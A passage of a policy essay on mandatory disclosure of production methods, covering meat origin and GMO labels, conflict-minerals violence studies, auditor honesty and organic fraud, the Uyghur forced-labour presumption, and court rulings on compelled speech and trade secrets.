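R-CALF USA, a ranchers' group that supported the labels, asked USDA to withdraw the report. It accused the economists of bias and objected that the cost estimates came from Informa Economics, a private consultancy whose clients, it said, opposed the rule. In its *Response to R-CALF USA's Request for Correction of Information* (2015), USDA rejected the charge of bias and said that only Informa's figures were broken down by stage of the supply chain. It accepted that the model held costs constant for ten years when they would probably fall as firms adapted.

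Other official figures are smaller or count different things. Food Safety News (2015) reported a USDA total of $2.6 billion a year for all foods that needed origin labels. When USDA dropped the beef and pork labels in 2016, it put the cumulative cost of both rules at $1.8 billion, according to GAO, and expected repeal to save less than that because firms had already adjusted. The $8 billion figure for beef is probably the right order of magnitude but looks like an upper estimate.

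### Firms that moved first

Packers changed what they bought even though shoppers apparently did not. Informa estimated that the labels added $1.50 to the cost of handling an all-American animal and between $45.50 and $59 for one of mixed origin, which gave packers a reason to refuse Canadian cattle. One study that Taylor and Tonsor cite found that the rule widened the price gap between Canadian and American cattle by $6.04 per hundred pounds, or nearly $80 on a 1,300-pound steer. USDA investigators found that packers had trouble selling beef from Canadian and Mexican animals. USDA explained that supermarkets found it cheaper to stock meat with a single label, which could be true even if their customers had no preference.

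Country-of-origin labelling may have hurt Canada less than the WTO thought when it authorised retaliation. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Demand factors key to measuring trade impacts of country of origin labeling* puts Canada's loss at about $0.67 billion a year, against the WTO's $0.92 billion, using a model that allows for how American buyers and sellers respond. With a lower assumed extra cost for foreign cattle, the estimate falls below $0.1 billion.

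The sugar market gives clearer evidence. Americans get sugar from cane, none of which is genetically engineered, and from beets, almost all of which are. The refined sugars are chemically identical, and from 2008 to 2015 their prices never differed by more than 2 cents a pound. Manufacturers then faced the prospect of fines under Vermont's law of $1,000 a day for each product without a proper label. In late 2015 and early 2016 Campbell Soup, General Mills, Hershey and others announced that they would switch to cane. Connecticut Public (2016) spoke to a beet farmer who had heard at the annual meeting of American Crystal, a growers' cooperative, that a third to a half of its customers were moving to non-GMO ingredients.

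Carter and Schaefer (2018), in *Impacts of Mandatory GE Food Labeling*, estimated how Vermont's labeling law affected American sugar prices. The law could hardly affect the world price of sugar, so they used that price to predict what American sugar would have cost without the law. Their tests showed that cane and beet prices diverged in May or July 2016. Over the next twelve months, beet sugar sold for about 13 per cent less than predicted, and cane for about 1 per cent more. Beet processors lost about $435 million and cane refiners gained about $40 million.

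The timing is hard to explain as coincidence, and several companies named Vermont's law as their reason. The size of the effect is less certain, because the United States had limited sugar imports from Mexico in December 2015 and an unusually good beet harvest would have lowered beet prices anyway. Across Carter and Schaefer's alternative models, the fall in beet prices ranges from 10 to 16 per cent and the rise in cane prices from 1 to 13 per cent.

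*GMOs* (2016), from the farm news service DTN, describes some companies adding labels and others changing ingredients to avoid them. General Mills, Kellogg's and ConAgra did some of both. They announced nationwide labels in March 2016, and Carter and Schaefer list them among the companies turning to cane sugar.

Firms changed their purchases, and a large market shifted, before most shoppers had seen a label. Manufacturers were guessing how shoppers would react, and the cereal data suggest that they overestimated the reaction. It is also unclear whether anything changed on the farm. Processors delivered more beet sugar in the year after the law than in the year before, so the switch mostly sent the same sugar to different buyers at a lower price.

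### Violence around the mines

A phone company that fears a bad report can likewise stop buying anything that might come from Congo. Many buyers did this in 2010 and 2011, and researchers have tried to measure what followed.

*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) uses the locations of small mines and violent incidents in eastern Congo from 2004 to 2012 to compare areas that lost their trade in tantalum, tin and tungsten with areas that did not, before and after the law passed. Armed groups looted civilians more often afterwards, and battles shifted from areas that mined the three metals towards areas that mined gold.

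Their explanation draws on the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit". An armed group that expects to tax a mine for years has reason to leave the miners enough to live on and to keep rival groups away. If the mine's trade collapses, the same group may do better by robbing villages or fighting for a gold mine, because smugglers can still sell gold. In a 2014 draft, Parker and Vadheim mention campaigners' claim that armed groups' profits from the three other minerals had fallen by 65 per cent. That claim and their explanation could both be true, since a militia that loses its income does not necessarily disband.

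Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) used a larger and more representative set of mines and added the years 2013 to 2015. In a territory with an average number of gold mines, they found that the incidence of battles rose by 44 per cent from its level before the law, looting by 51 per cent and violence against civilians by 28 per cent. Their short account for the Cato Institute, *More Legislation, More Violence*, adds that some armed groups turned to charcoal, cannabis and palm oil for money. The main weakness of the study is that gold was near a record price in 2011, which made gold mines worth fighting over regardless of the law.

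Bloem's *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (2023) looked at the wider Great Lakes region of Africa and also found that violence rose after the law. Baik and colleagues (2024) covered a longer period and found a more mixed pattern, though they too report that violence intensified.

Mining families also lost income. By one estimate, the policy raised the probability of infant death by at least 143 per cent among children born before 2013 in villages near the regulated deposits. The researchers suspect that mothers could afford less health care, though their evidence for that is only suggestive.

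GAO's data covered the longest period, from July 2004 to December 2022. Using a database of reported violent events, GAO compared districts of eastern Congo that the SEC's rule should have affected with districts that it should not have, accounting for mine locations and mineral prices. It found no evidence that the rule had made violence less common or less intense. It found that violence had spread, especially around informal gold mines, and suggested that this might be partly because gold is easy to smuggle.

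GAO also compared eight neighbouring countries with other poor countries and found no change in the number of violent events. That comparison stopped in August 2015, after only two rounds of company filings.

The SEC disagreed with some of the findings and objected to parts of GAO's method. GAO adjusted its analysis in response and reported that the results did not materially change. The finding that the rule did not reduce violence seems more reliable than the finding that violence spread. Conflict in eastern Congo has many causes, including the return of M23, and better reporting from remote mining areas would look the same in the data as violence spreading to new places.

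### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the different periods the studies cover. Congress passed the law in July 2010, but companies did not file disclosures until 2014. Parker and Vadheim's data end before 2014, so they measured how buyers reacted to the prospect of disclosure. Stoop and colleagues' data include two rounds of filings, and GAO's include nine.

The Congolese government also banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. The ban began within weeks of section 1502 becoming law and closed many of the mines that foreign buyers were abandoning, so no comparison of these areas can cleanly separate their effects. This is the biggest problem with blaming section 1502 alone for the early violence. The overlap matters less for later years, though the ban may have had lasting effects if armed groups that moved to the gold mines stayed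 there.

The measured effect also depends on the geographic unit a researcher chooses. Suppose two neighbouring territories, one with coltan and one with gold, each have ten battles a year, and then five battles move from the coltan territory to the gold one. A researcher who compares the two will find that the gold territory gained ten battles relative to the other, although the total is still twenty, while one who treats both as a single district will find no change. Some of the large increases around gold mines may therefore be fighting that moved, which is bad for the people living there but does not raise violence overall.

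The fighting could move to gold mines because gold, as Parker and Vadheim treat it, was exempt from the rule in practice. A study that pools the four minerals can miss a fall in fighting around tin mines and a rise around gold mines if the two cancel out.

Together these studies provide fairly strong evidence that the early boycott harmed people near the mines, though the Congolese ban was also partly responsible. They provide much less evidence about the effect of the filings themselves, which began after the trade had moved.

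### Campaigners and investors

Campaigning changed purchases of GM food before firms had to disclose anything. Adalja and colleagues used Google searches on GMO topics to measure local attention, and tracked 55 newly launched non-GMO cereals. Attention explained 36 per cent of the cereals' local uptake in the published version of the study, *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (2023). In states with a legislative fight over labels, they estimate that 17 of the new cereals won an average market share of 0.65 per cent, compared with 0.46 per cent without the extra attention. Attention raised market share even in states that rejected the label.

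People who search for GMOs may already dislike them, so part of this could reflect existing taste. But the cereals' prices and availability did not vary with local searches, so neither explains the pattern. Kolodinsky and Lusk assumed Vermont had no organised campaigning because it held no ballot on the law. However, leaders of the coalition behind the law told Adalja and colleagues that they ran a series of local campaigns after it passed. State officials also ran campaigns while they wrote the detailed rules in 2015. These campaigns could explain why opposition in Vermont peaked just before the labels arrived.

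The conflict minerals rule was supposed to give campaigners and investors facts about individual companies. People GAO interviewed credited it with making the public more aware of the trade, but this is informed opinion without a comparison group, and some of the awareness came from the campaign that got the law passed. When a phone company lists its smelters but cannot say which country the minerals came from or whether an armed group profited, campaigners have little they can use to single it out from other phone companies.

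## Who should have to prove a claim about production, and who should pay the checker?

Campaigners and shoppers can use a disclosure only if it is true. If no test of the product can expose a lie, a firm with no scruples will tell the truth only if it expects to lose more by lying than it gains. The firm stays honest if p × F > G, where p is the chance of being caught, F is what it loses if caught, and G is what it gains by hiding the truth.

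Suppose a grain dealer buys 100,000 bushels of ordinary corn and sells them as organic for an extra $4 a bushel, gaining $400,000. If discovery would cost him $2 million and has a 5 per cent chance of happening, his expected penalty is only $100,000, so lying is profitable. To deter him, a regulator would have to raise the penalty above $8 million or the chance of discovery above 20 per cent. Raising the penalty may be cheaper, but a dealer worth $1 million cannot pay $8 million, and prosecutors met the same limit with the honey supplier Groeb Farms. So regulators mostly have to raise the chance of discovery or reduce the gain from lying.

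Audits raise the chance of discovery. An auditor who spots the ordinary corn half the time would raise the expected penalty to $1 million, provided he reports what he finds. If he keeps quiet nine times out of ten, the chance of discovery falls back to 5 per cent.

Whistleblowers also raise the chance that the fraud comes out, because the dealer cannot run it alone. Suppose four other people know about it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of talking. Together with the original 5 per cent, that raises the chance to about 23 per cent and the expected penalty to about $452,000, which is more than he gains.

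A presumption reduces the gain from fraud. A firm without records gains nothing by staying silent, as with soybeans under the US labelling rule, so the grain dealer would have to forge records. If the forgeries cost him $150,000, his gain would fall to $250,000, and any chance of discovery above 12.5 per cent would deter him. The forged invoices would also be evidence that an investigator could find.

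### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors often have a reason to keep quiet, because the firm they check also hires them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the firm doesn't hire its auditor. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, highly polluting plants must have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Normally, each plant picks and pays its auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the samples.

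The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees. Near the end, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

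Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply without looking implausible. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

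About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

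The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the ones furthest above it. The regulator's penalties explain this well. Honest audits made every plant more likely to be caught, but only the worst polluters were likely to be punished severely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent when a plant was only slightly over.

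The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even with rechecks. Without rechecks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. They put the cost at about $1,300 a plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. The two-year experiment may also have been too short to show whether the engineers would eventually collude with the auditors they were checking.

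### The largest organic fraud in American history

Organic certification in the United States resembles Gujarat's old system in that each farm chooses its certifier and pays it for annual inspections. USDA sets the standards and accredits the certifiers. The Scholars Strategy Network counted 48 certifiers based in the country (20 government bodies, 17 businesses and 11 non-profits) and found that they compete for clients. The U.S. Code bars a certifier from inspecting an operation in which it has a commercial interest, but the inspection fee does not count as one.

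Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain through his Iowa brokerage between 2010 and 2017, over 90 per cent of it falsely labelled organic, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*. Some of the grain came from other growers, some came from certified fields that he or his suppliers had sprayed with banned chemicals, and some was a mixture. In 2016 his sales equalled about 7 per cent of the country's organic corn and 8 per cent of its organic soybeans. Most of the grain he sold fed chickens and cattle, whose meat reached shoppers as organic.

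Constant could have been stopped in 2007. A Nevada soybean-pressing company had bought a railcar of his organic beans, and a laboratory found that one sample was as much as 20 per cent genetically modified. The company lost $100,000. Its certifier, the state's agriculture department, complained to USDA, but nothing came of it, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Company implicated in organic grain fraud connected to similar incident in 2007*. Around the same time, Constant's former business partner told a certifier that he was uneasy and suggested an unannounced inspection (Roseboro 2021, *New Yorker magazine article cites The Organic & Non-GMO Report*).

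Constant learned from the episode and kept to grain that was not genetically modified, according to the Associated Press' *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020). He therefore no longer told the one lie that a laboratory could reliably expose. Chinese honey producers similarly stopped using the antibiotic that customs tested for. A test can find pesticide on corn only if the inspector takes a sample before the residue washes off, and few certifiers tried. In 2010 USDA's inspector general reviewed four certifiers responsible for 5,000 operations and found that none tested for residues.

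His certifier, Quality Assurance International, approved his operation for more than a decade. One of its inspectors, a friend of his from the state organic association, found nothing wrong and says she was not lenient. Food Processing's *Fake Organics, Real Pain*, an opinion piece in a trade magazine, says that he hired a second certifier because the first had grown suspicious. If so, he turned to another checker, as a Gujarat plant could when its auditor was awkward.

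But the fee probably wasn't the main problem. Constant was selling far more grain than his certified land could grow, and nobody had the job of comparing the two figures. A competitor noticed that he was flooding the market at prices too low for organic grain and tipped off the government. An honest certifier who looked only at his fields might have missed the fraud too. Checkers who don't depend on clients' fees also get fooled. An Iowa farmer hid his use of banned treated seed from a state agency and later went to prison for 33 months, according to *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa.

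Constant agreed to forfeit $128 million, and a judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison. The Associated Press reports that he took about $140 million for grain that was probably worth half as much, so he gained roughly $70 million from the fraud. Leaving prison aside, the expected loss from even a $128 million forfeiture outweighs that gain only if the chance of discovery is above about 55 per cent. He also had no assets left to forfeit, having lost many millions of dollars on a fish farm.

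### What changed for organic food

Since March 2024, USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) has required certifiers to check at each annual inspection that the quantities a business sells match what it grew or bought, and to trace products back to the previous certified owner. Certifiers must also inspect at least 5 per cent of their clients without notice each year. Most brokers, traders and importers now need certification, which closes a gap that a South Dakota grain seller had exploited. After USDA revoked his businesses' certificates, he and his partners set up new brokerages that needed none. Every organic shipment from abroad needs an import certificate. USDA expected the changes to cost about $19 million a year and to bring benefits of about $33 million.

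Comparing quantities would have made Constant's fraud much harder, though a dealer who keeps a second set of books can still hide sales from the certifier. USDA still lets the farm pick and pay its certifier. The certifier carries out the surprise visits itself, so they don't check the certifier's own work. If certifiers chose farms purely at random, a farm could expect one such visit in twenty years. In Gujarat, someone independent of the auditor repeated one reading in five. The closest American equivalent is USDA's audits of certifiers, such as the one described in its *Audit & Corrective Action Report* (2025) on Quality Assurance International.

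USDA's experience abroad suggests that the choice of checker matters. India's agricultural export agency used to accredit the organic certifiers there, but USDA found their controls too weak and ended the arrangement in January 2021. Indian businesses had eighteen months to find a certifier that USDA itself had accredited. The number of certified businesses fell from 4,023 to 1,471, and the average value of organic imports from India fell by about 40 per cent. In the Black Sea region, USDA kept the existing certifiers but compared farms' sales with plausible yields and investigated suspicious shipments. At least 180 operations there, 60 per cent of the total, lost their certificates.

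USDA interprets these drops as a sign of how much fraud there had been. But some of the Indian businesses may have been honest and found a new certificate too expensive or too much trouble, so 63 per cent is better treated as an upper limit on the fraud than as an estimate of it.

### When the importer must prove innocence

An organic certificate shifts the burden of proof to any buyer or official who doubts the grain. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, keeps the burden on the seller. Customs officials must presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, involved forced labour, and must bar it from the United States. This includes goods made elsewhere from Xinjiang materials, such as a shirt sewn in Vietnam from Xinjiang cotton.

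An importer whose goods customs has stopped can argue that the Act does not apply by showing that no part of the goods came from Xinjiang or a listed company. Otherwise, it must prove that nobody used forced labour to make them. The law firm Foley & Lardner's guide *What Every Multinational Should Know About … the New CBP Supply Chain Integrity* (2026) explains that this proof requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard well above the usual civil test of more likely than not. Since January 2026, importers have had to make either case through an online portal, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Launch of the Forced Labor Portal*.

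In its June 2026 guidance, the agency tells importers to map their suppliers and keep records that reach back to the raw material, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026). For the Vietnamese shirt, the importer needs papers that connect it to the fabric, the yarn and the bales of cotton, with quantities that agree at each step. Isotope tests can help show where the cotton grew, but not who picked it or who sewed the shirt. Proving free labour inside Xinjiang is close to impossible, because outside inspectors cannot work there freely and workers cannot safely complain to them. In practice, the presumption therefore bans the region's goods, and importers succeed by showing that they bought elsewhere.

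### What customs has stopped

Customs had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth about $3.8 billion under the Act by early 2026, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Solar equipment was an early target. PV Tech's *US customs detained 2GW of PV modules in 2022 under UFLPA* reports that customs held 1,423 shipments that year. Customs stopped the most shipments in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about 7,325, which was over 50 per cent more than the year before. Most of these stops probably came early in the year, since The Capitol Forum, a news service, found that stops between March and July were 40 per cent below the same months of 2024.

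Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), gives 17,651 detentions and 10,959 refusals for October 2024 to April 2026. If Troutman Pepper Locke's numbers are right, these are too large for nineteen months, and they look more like totals since 2022. Whichever period they cover, customs refused about 62 per cent of the shipments it stopped.

Importers now rarely get stopped goods back. Customs had released 37.7 per cent of the first 4,269 shipments it stopped by May 2023, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but only about 6.5 per cent of those it stopped in fiscal year 2025. Customs may have become better at picking out the right shipments, or importers may be failing to document innocent ones, and the release rate doesn't show which. Suppose customs stops 100 shipments and releases ten. If only ten had no link to Xinjiang, and all ten had complete records, customs made no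 mistakes. If 20 had no link but only half of those had complete records, customs wrongly refused ten.

A refusal also doesn't take the goods off the world market. The exporter can sell them in another country, and a clothing factory can keep Xinjiang cotton out of its American orders while using it for everyone else's. This is easier when fewer countries have a ban. In June 2026 the US Trade Representative found that 54 of 60 economies it had investigated had no effective ban on imports made with forced labour, and that the other six did not enforce theirs properly. It proposed extra duties, generally of 10 to 12.5 per cent, on imports from all of them, and finalised the investigation in July, as Wicks reported in *Daybreak July 24*. The European Union has passed its own ban, which applies from December 2027, but the authorities will have to establish that forced labour took place. Steptoe,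 a law firm, contrasts the European emphasis on human rights due diligence with the American emphasis on documents.

### Innocent firms without records

The best argument for the presumption is that the importer can get the evidence more easily than the government can. Customs officers cannot walk into a spinning mill in China, but an importer can refuse to buy from a mill that won't hand over its records. A firm may lawfully answer "could not determine" under the conflict minerals rule, but under the Uyghur Act that answer leaves the container at the port, so the importer has a strong reason to find out.

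Critics reply that this assumes bargaining power that many importers don't have. Tariff Center, a commercial site that publishes compliance guides, argues that small firms usually know their direct supplier but not the source of its yarn, metal or chemicals, and that small suppliers seldom volunteer documents for each transaction. A large retailer can make such records a condition of a big order, but a small one may not ask for them until customs has stopped its goods and the supplier has already been paid. The detained goods then tie up the firm's capital for weeks or months and run up storage charges. Tariff Center has an interest in making compliance sound difficult, but the unanswered conflict minerals surveys support its point about bargaining power.

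The presumption also hurts honest producers in Xinjiang. A farm there that pays free workers a fair wage has no credible way to show it, so it loses its American customers just as farms that use forced labour do. The Rwandan minister's complaint about an "Africa-free" market applies here too. American lawmakers could answer that no private record from the region deserves much trust when the state organises the coercion.

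## Do trade secrets and free speech protect a firm's methods from disclosure?

In the United States, a firm with complete records of how it makes a product may still refuse to publish them and base that refusal on the Constitution. The First Amendment limits compelled speech, meaning statements the government forces someone to make. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without paying for it, and a trade secret can count as property. Firms have used both arguments against rules that require them to disclose their methods, and Elon Musk's company xAI is now using them against California's training data law.

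### Two tests for compelled statements

American courts protect commercial speech, such as advertising, less than political speech, because they value it mainly for what it tells buyers. One of the two usual tests comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. Since then, a government that regulates truthful commercial speech has had to show that it has a substantial interest, that the rule directly advances that interest, and that the rule is not much broader than it needs to be. Courts usually expect evidence that the rule works.

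*Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they would still owe other expenses. Ohio required lawyers to disclose this, and the Court upheld the requirement because it thought a business had only a "minimal" interest in keeping a particular fact out of its advertising. The government may therefore require a firm to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement reasonably serves its purpose and does not unduly burden the firm.

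Courts usually uphold disclosure rules under Zauderer and often strike them down under Central Hudson, so much of the litigation is about which test applies. A firm may also argue that the required statement is not commercial speech. If the court agrees, it applies strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the government must show a compelling interest and a very close fit between the law and that interest.

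Zauderer doesn't clearly cover process disclosure rules. Ohio was correcting a misleading advertisement, but a can of soybean oil with no mention of seed on its label has no misleading claim to correct. The government therefore has to argue that Zauderer also covers facts that buyers should have for reasons other than correcting a misleading claim.

### Milk from treated cows

In the 1990s, Vermont required a label on milk from cows that had received rBST, a synthetic growth hormone that increases milk production. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's *International Dairy Foods Ass'n v. Amestoy* (1995), the law applied whenever a farmer had used rBST to produce milk for retail sale in the state. The FDA had found no significant difference between milk from treated and untreated cows, so the label told shoppers only how the milk was produced.

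Dairy manufacturers asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a law while the case against it proceeds. The district court refused, but in 1996 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Vermont, reversed that decision.

The appeals court applied the Central Hudson test and decided the case on the requirement of a substantial state interest. The majority thought Vermont was relying on shoppers' wish to know, and that "consumer curiosity alone" was not enough. Otherwise, they reasoned, states could make manufacturers disclose anything about their production methods. The majority would have wanted a health or safety concern, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an advocacy group for journalists. The dissenting judge thought Vermont had offered enough: the hormone's effects on people and cows, the survival of small dairy farms, and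 a fear of manipulating nature. So the judges disagreed about what Vermont's reasons were as well as about the law.

The manufacturers' lawyer welcomed the ruling in *Federal Appeals Court Finds State Food Labeling Law Unconstitutional* (Rosenbaum and Taylor, 1996), writing that it cast serious doubt on rules that merely satisfy a public "right to know". The ruling is hard to reconcile with Kysar's view that people may reasonably care how others make things, whether or not the product is any different. But it has had less influence than Rosenbaum and Taylor suggested. In 2001 the same appeals court applied Zauderer to another Vermont law, which required labels on products containing mercury, and upheld it. Vermont's aim there was to keep mercury out of the environment, not just to satisfy consumers' curiosity.

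### Where the steer was born

While the WTO dispute was still going on, packers and other livestock businesses challenged the meat labels in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. They objected to the 2013 rule, which required labels to name the country where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The court upheld the labels in *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014), with two of the eleven judges dissenting.

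The majority first held that Zauderer is not limited to preventing deception. The Supreme Court had reasoned that a firm has little interest in withholding a plain fact, and the majority thought that interest was just as small when the government had some other aim. The judges left open whether Zauderer would accept a government interest that was less than substantial, because they found this one substantial. Congress had required origin marks on imports since 1890, shoppers had shown that they wanted them on food, and origin labels could limit the damage from an outbreak of disease. One member of Congress had described how the whole cantaloupe market collapsed after some imported melons were found to be contaminated, because shoppers could not tell where the melons in the shops came from.

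The livestock businesses did not dispute that the labels were true. They objected to the word "slaughtered", but the rule allowed "harvested" instead. The court did not ask for evidence that the labels worked, because a reasonable disclosure rule meant to inform shoppers about a product achieves that aim by informing them. Taylor and Tonsor had found no sign that the labels changed what Americans bought, which might have mattered under Central Hudson but could not matter here.

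Judge Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, agreed with the result but would have applied the Central Hudson test. He thought the government's stated interest in giving consumers information was circular, since every disclosure rule gives consumers information. He did not think shoppers' curiosity could justify compulsory labels, for example about whether illegal immigrants made a product or how a firm's owners vote. He voted to uphold the meat labels because the United States had a long-standing interest in helping its farmers and manufacturers compete with foreign ones.

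Government lawyers had avoided that argument, and another panel of the same court later pointed out why. Canada and Mexico were accusing the United States of protectionism at the WTO, where an argument that helped the label in a U.S. court could have hurt it.

### "Not found to be DRC conflict free"

The conflict minerals rule required companies whose products contained untraceable metals to state, both in a report to the SEC and on their websites, that those products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and a three-judge panel ruled in its favor in April 2014. The panel reconsidered after the meat case and reached the same result in August 2015, by two votes to one.

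In *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (2015), the D.C. Circuit majority held that the lenient *Zauderer* test covers advertising and labels at the point of sale, not annual reports to a regulator. The SEC's conflict minerals rule therefore had to pass at least the stricter *Central Hudson* test. It had already failed that test in 2014, because the SEC had not shown that a milder approach, such as a list compiled by the government itself, would work less well.

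The majority then held that the rule would fail even if Zauderer applied, because nobody had shown that the disclosures would help the Congo. Congress had held no hearings on the provision's likely effect, and the SEC had conceded that it could not quantify the benefits. The judges also cited reports that buyers were avoiding the region and putting miners out of work. The court had asked for no such proof in the meat case, but the two laws had different purposes. A label that says "Born in Canada" informs the shopper as soon as she reads it. The conflict minerals rule was meant to reduce violence, and a statement on a phone company's website does that only if investors or customers react, buyers change suppliers, and the militia then loses money and stops fighting.

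Finally, the majority thought the phrase was not "purely factual and uncontroversial". Judge Randolph wrote that products do not fight wars, and that the label made a company "confess blood on its hands" even if the company condemned the fighting. The majority did not accept that the statute's definition of the term made the label factual, because a government could then define "fair trade" and make companies say that their goods were not fair trade.

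Judge Srinivasan, dissenting, thought that a company should have no free speech objection to saying whether its product contains minerals from the Congo or its neighbours. The majority did not rule otherwise, since it struck down only the compulsory phrase and left in place the duty to investigate and report the findings. The weakest part of the majority opinion is its account of what counts as controversial. Judge Randolph, who wrote it, remarked that the full court had called country-of-origin labels uncontroversial even though they had caused an international trade dispute.

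Of the three grounds, the wording is the easiest for a legislature to fix, because it can require firms to state the facts and let readers judge them. Proof of effect is harder to supply. If lawmakers say they only want to inform buyers, a court may reject that reason, as one did in Vermont's case in 1996. If they say the law will change conditions elsewhere, a court may ask for evidence that disclosure will do so. The meat labels survived because they had more than a century of history, which a law about a new technology can't have.

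### When publishing a secret takes property

A firm that loses on free speech grounds can still argue that disclosure takes its property. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Monsanto had to register its pesticides before selling them, and to do so it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research on their safety. Federal law let the agency use this research in evaluating rivals' applications and disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that a trade secret is property if state law treats it as such, and that disclosure destroys that property because the owner can no longer exclude others from it. Whether the government owed compensation depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the research.

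| When Monsanto submitted the research | What federal law promised at the time | Was disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing about confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | To keep material marked as a trade secret confidential | Yes, if it cost Monsanto the secret's value |
| After September 1978 | That the agency could publish health and safety data | No |

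After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms when it chose to submit its research in return for a registration. Even for research submitted between 1972 and 1978, the Court would not block disclosure, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards.

Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes, snuff and chewing tobacco in order of relative amount, leaving out tobacco and water. The companies kept these lists secret, but according to the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*, the state could publish them whenever that "could reduce risks to public health". The companies sued before the state had published anything.

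The tobacco companies won in the First Circuit in 2002 by two votes to one. Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, and Judge Lipez, who dissented, both weighed the usual factors in cases where regulation reduces the value of property: the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Judge Selya agreed with Torruella's result but thought *Monsanto* had made this weighing unnecessary for trade secrets, because the owner's expectations could settle the question on their own. Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), a summary on a site that tracks tobacco litigation, gives two main reasons for the outcome. Massachusetts had not tailored the law closely enough to public health, so the speculative gains did not justify the loss of the secrets. The state also offered the companies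 nothing substantial in return, and could not make them give up secrets just to go on selling a legal product.

The second reason means that a state can't simply announce a disclosure rule and then treat every later sale as consent, although a legislature might have thought so after Monsanto. The Massachusetts companies had notice, and the judges still protected them. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a 2015 case about raisin growers, saying that selling produce across state lines is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property.

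The court in Reilly also went further than Monsanto on the remedy, blocking the law instead of leaving the companies to seek payment later. In a commentary, the law firm Holland & Knight (2004) asked whether an injunction is ever proper under the Takings Clause, which mentions only compensation, and noted that Reilly would not settle the question. Money is often a poor substitute for an injunction, since a firm would have to prove what its secret was worth after its rivals had read it.

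### Secrets that firms declare for themselves

A legislature can avoid most of these claims by letting firms leave their secrets out. Fracking rules show what the public loses when firms also decide what counts as a secret. Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals down a well at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. Neighbours worry about what the chemicals may do to their water. In 2010 states began to require companies to disclose the chemicals, and many came to use FracFocus, a public website that two organisations of state officials launched in 2011.

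A typical form on the site lists the products that went down the well, such as a biocide or a friction reducer, and the ingredients of each. If a company considers an ingredient secret, it writes "proprietary" or a similar term in place of the chemical's name. In most states nobody checks the claim unless someone challenges it. Texas allows challenges only from state agencies, the owner of the land and the owners of adjoining land, so other nearby residents cannot bring one. Wyoming requires a regulator to approve each claim. Environmental groups there asked for the withheld names, and in 2014 the state's supreme court held that the regulator had to judge the claims against the definition of a trade secret in public records law.

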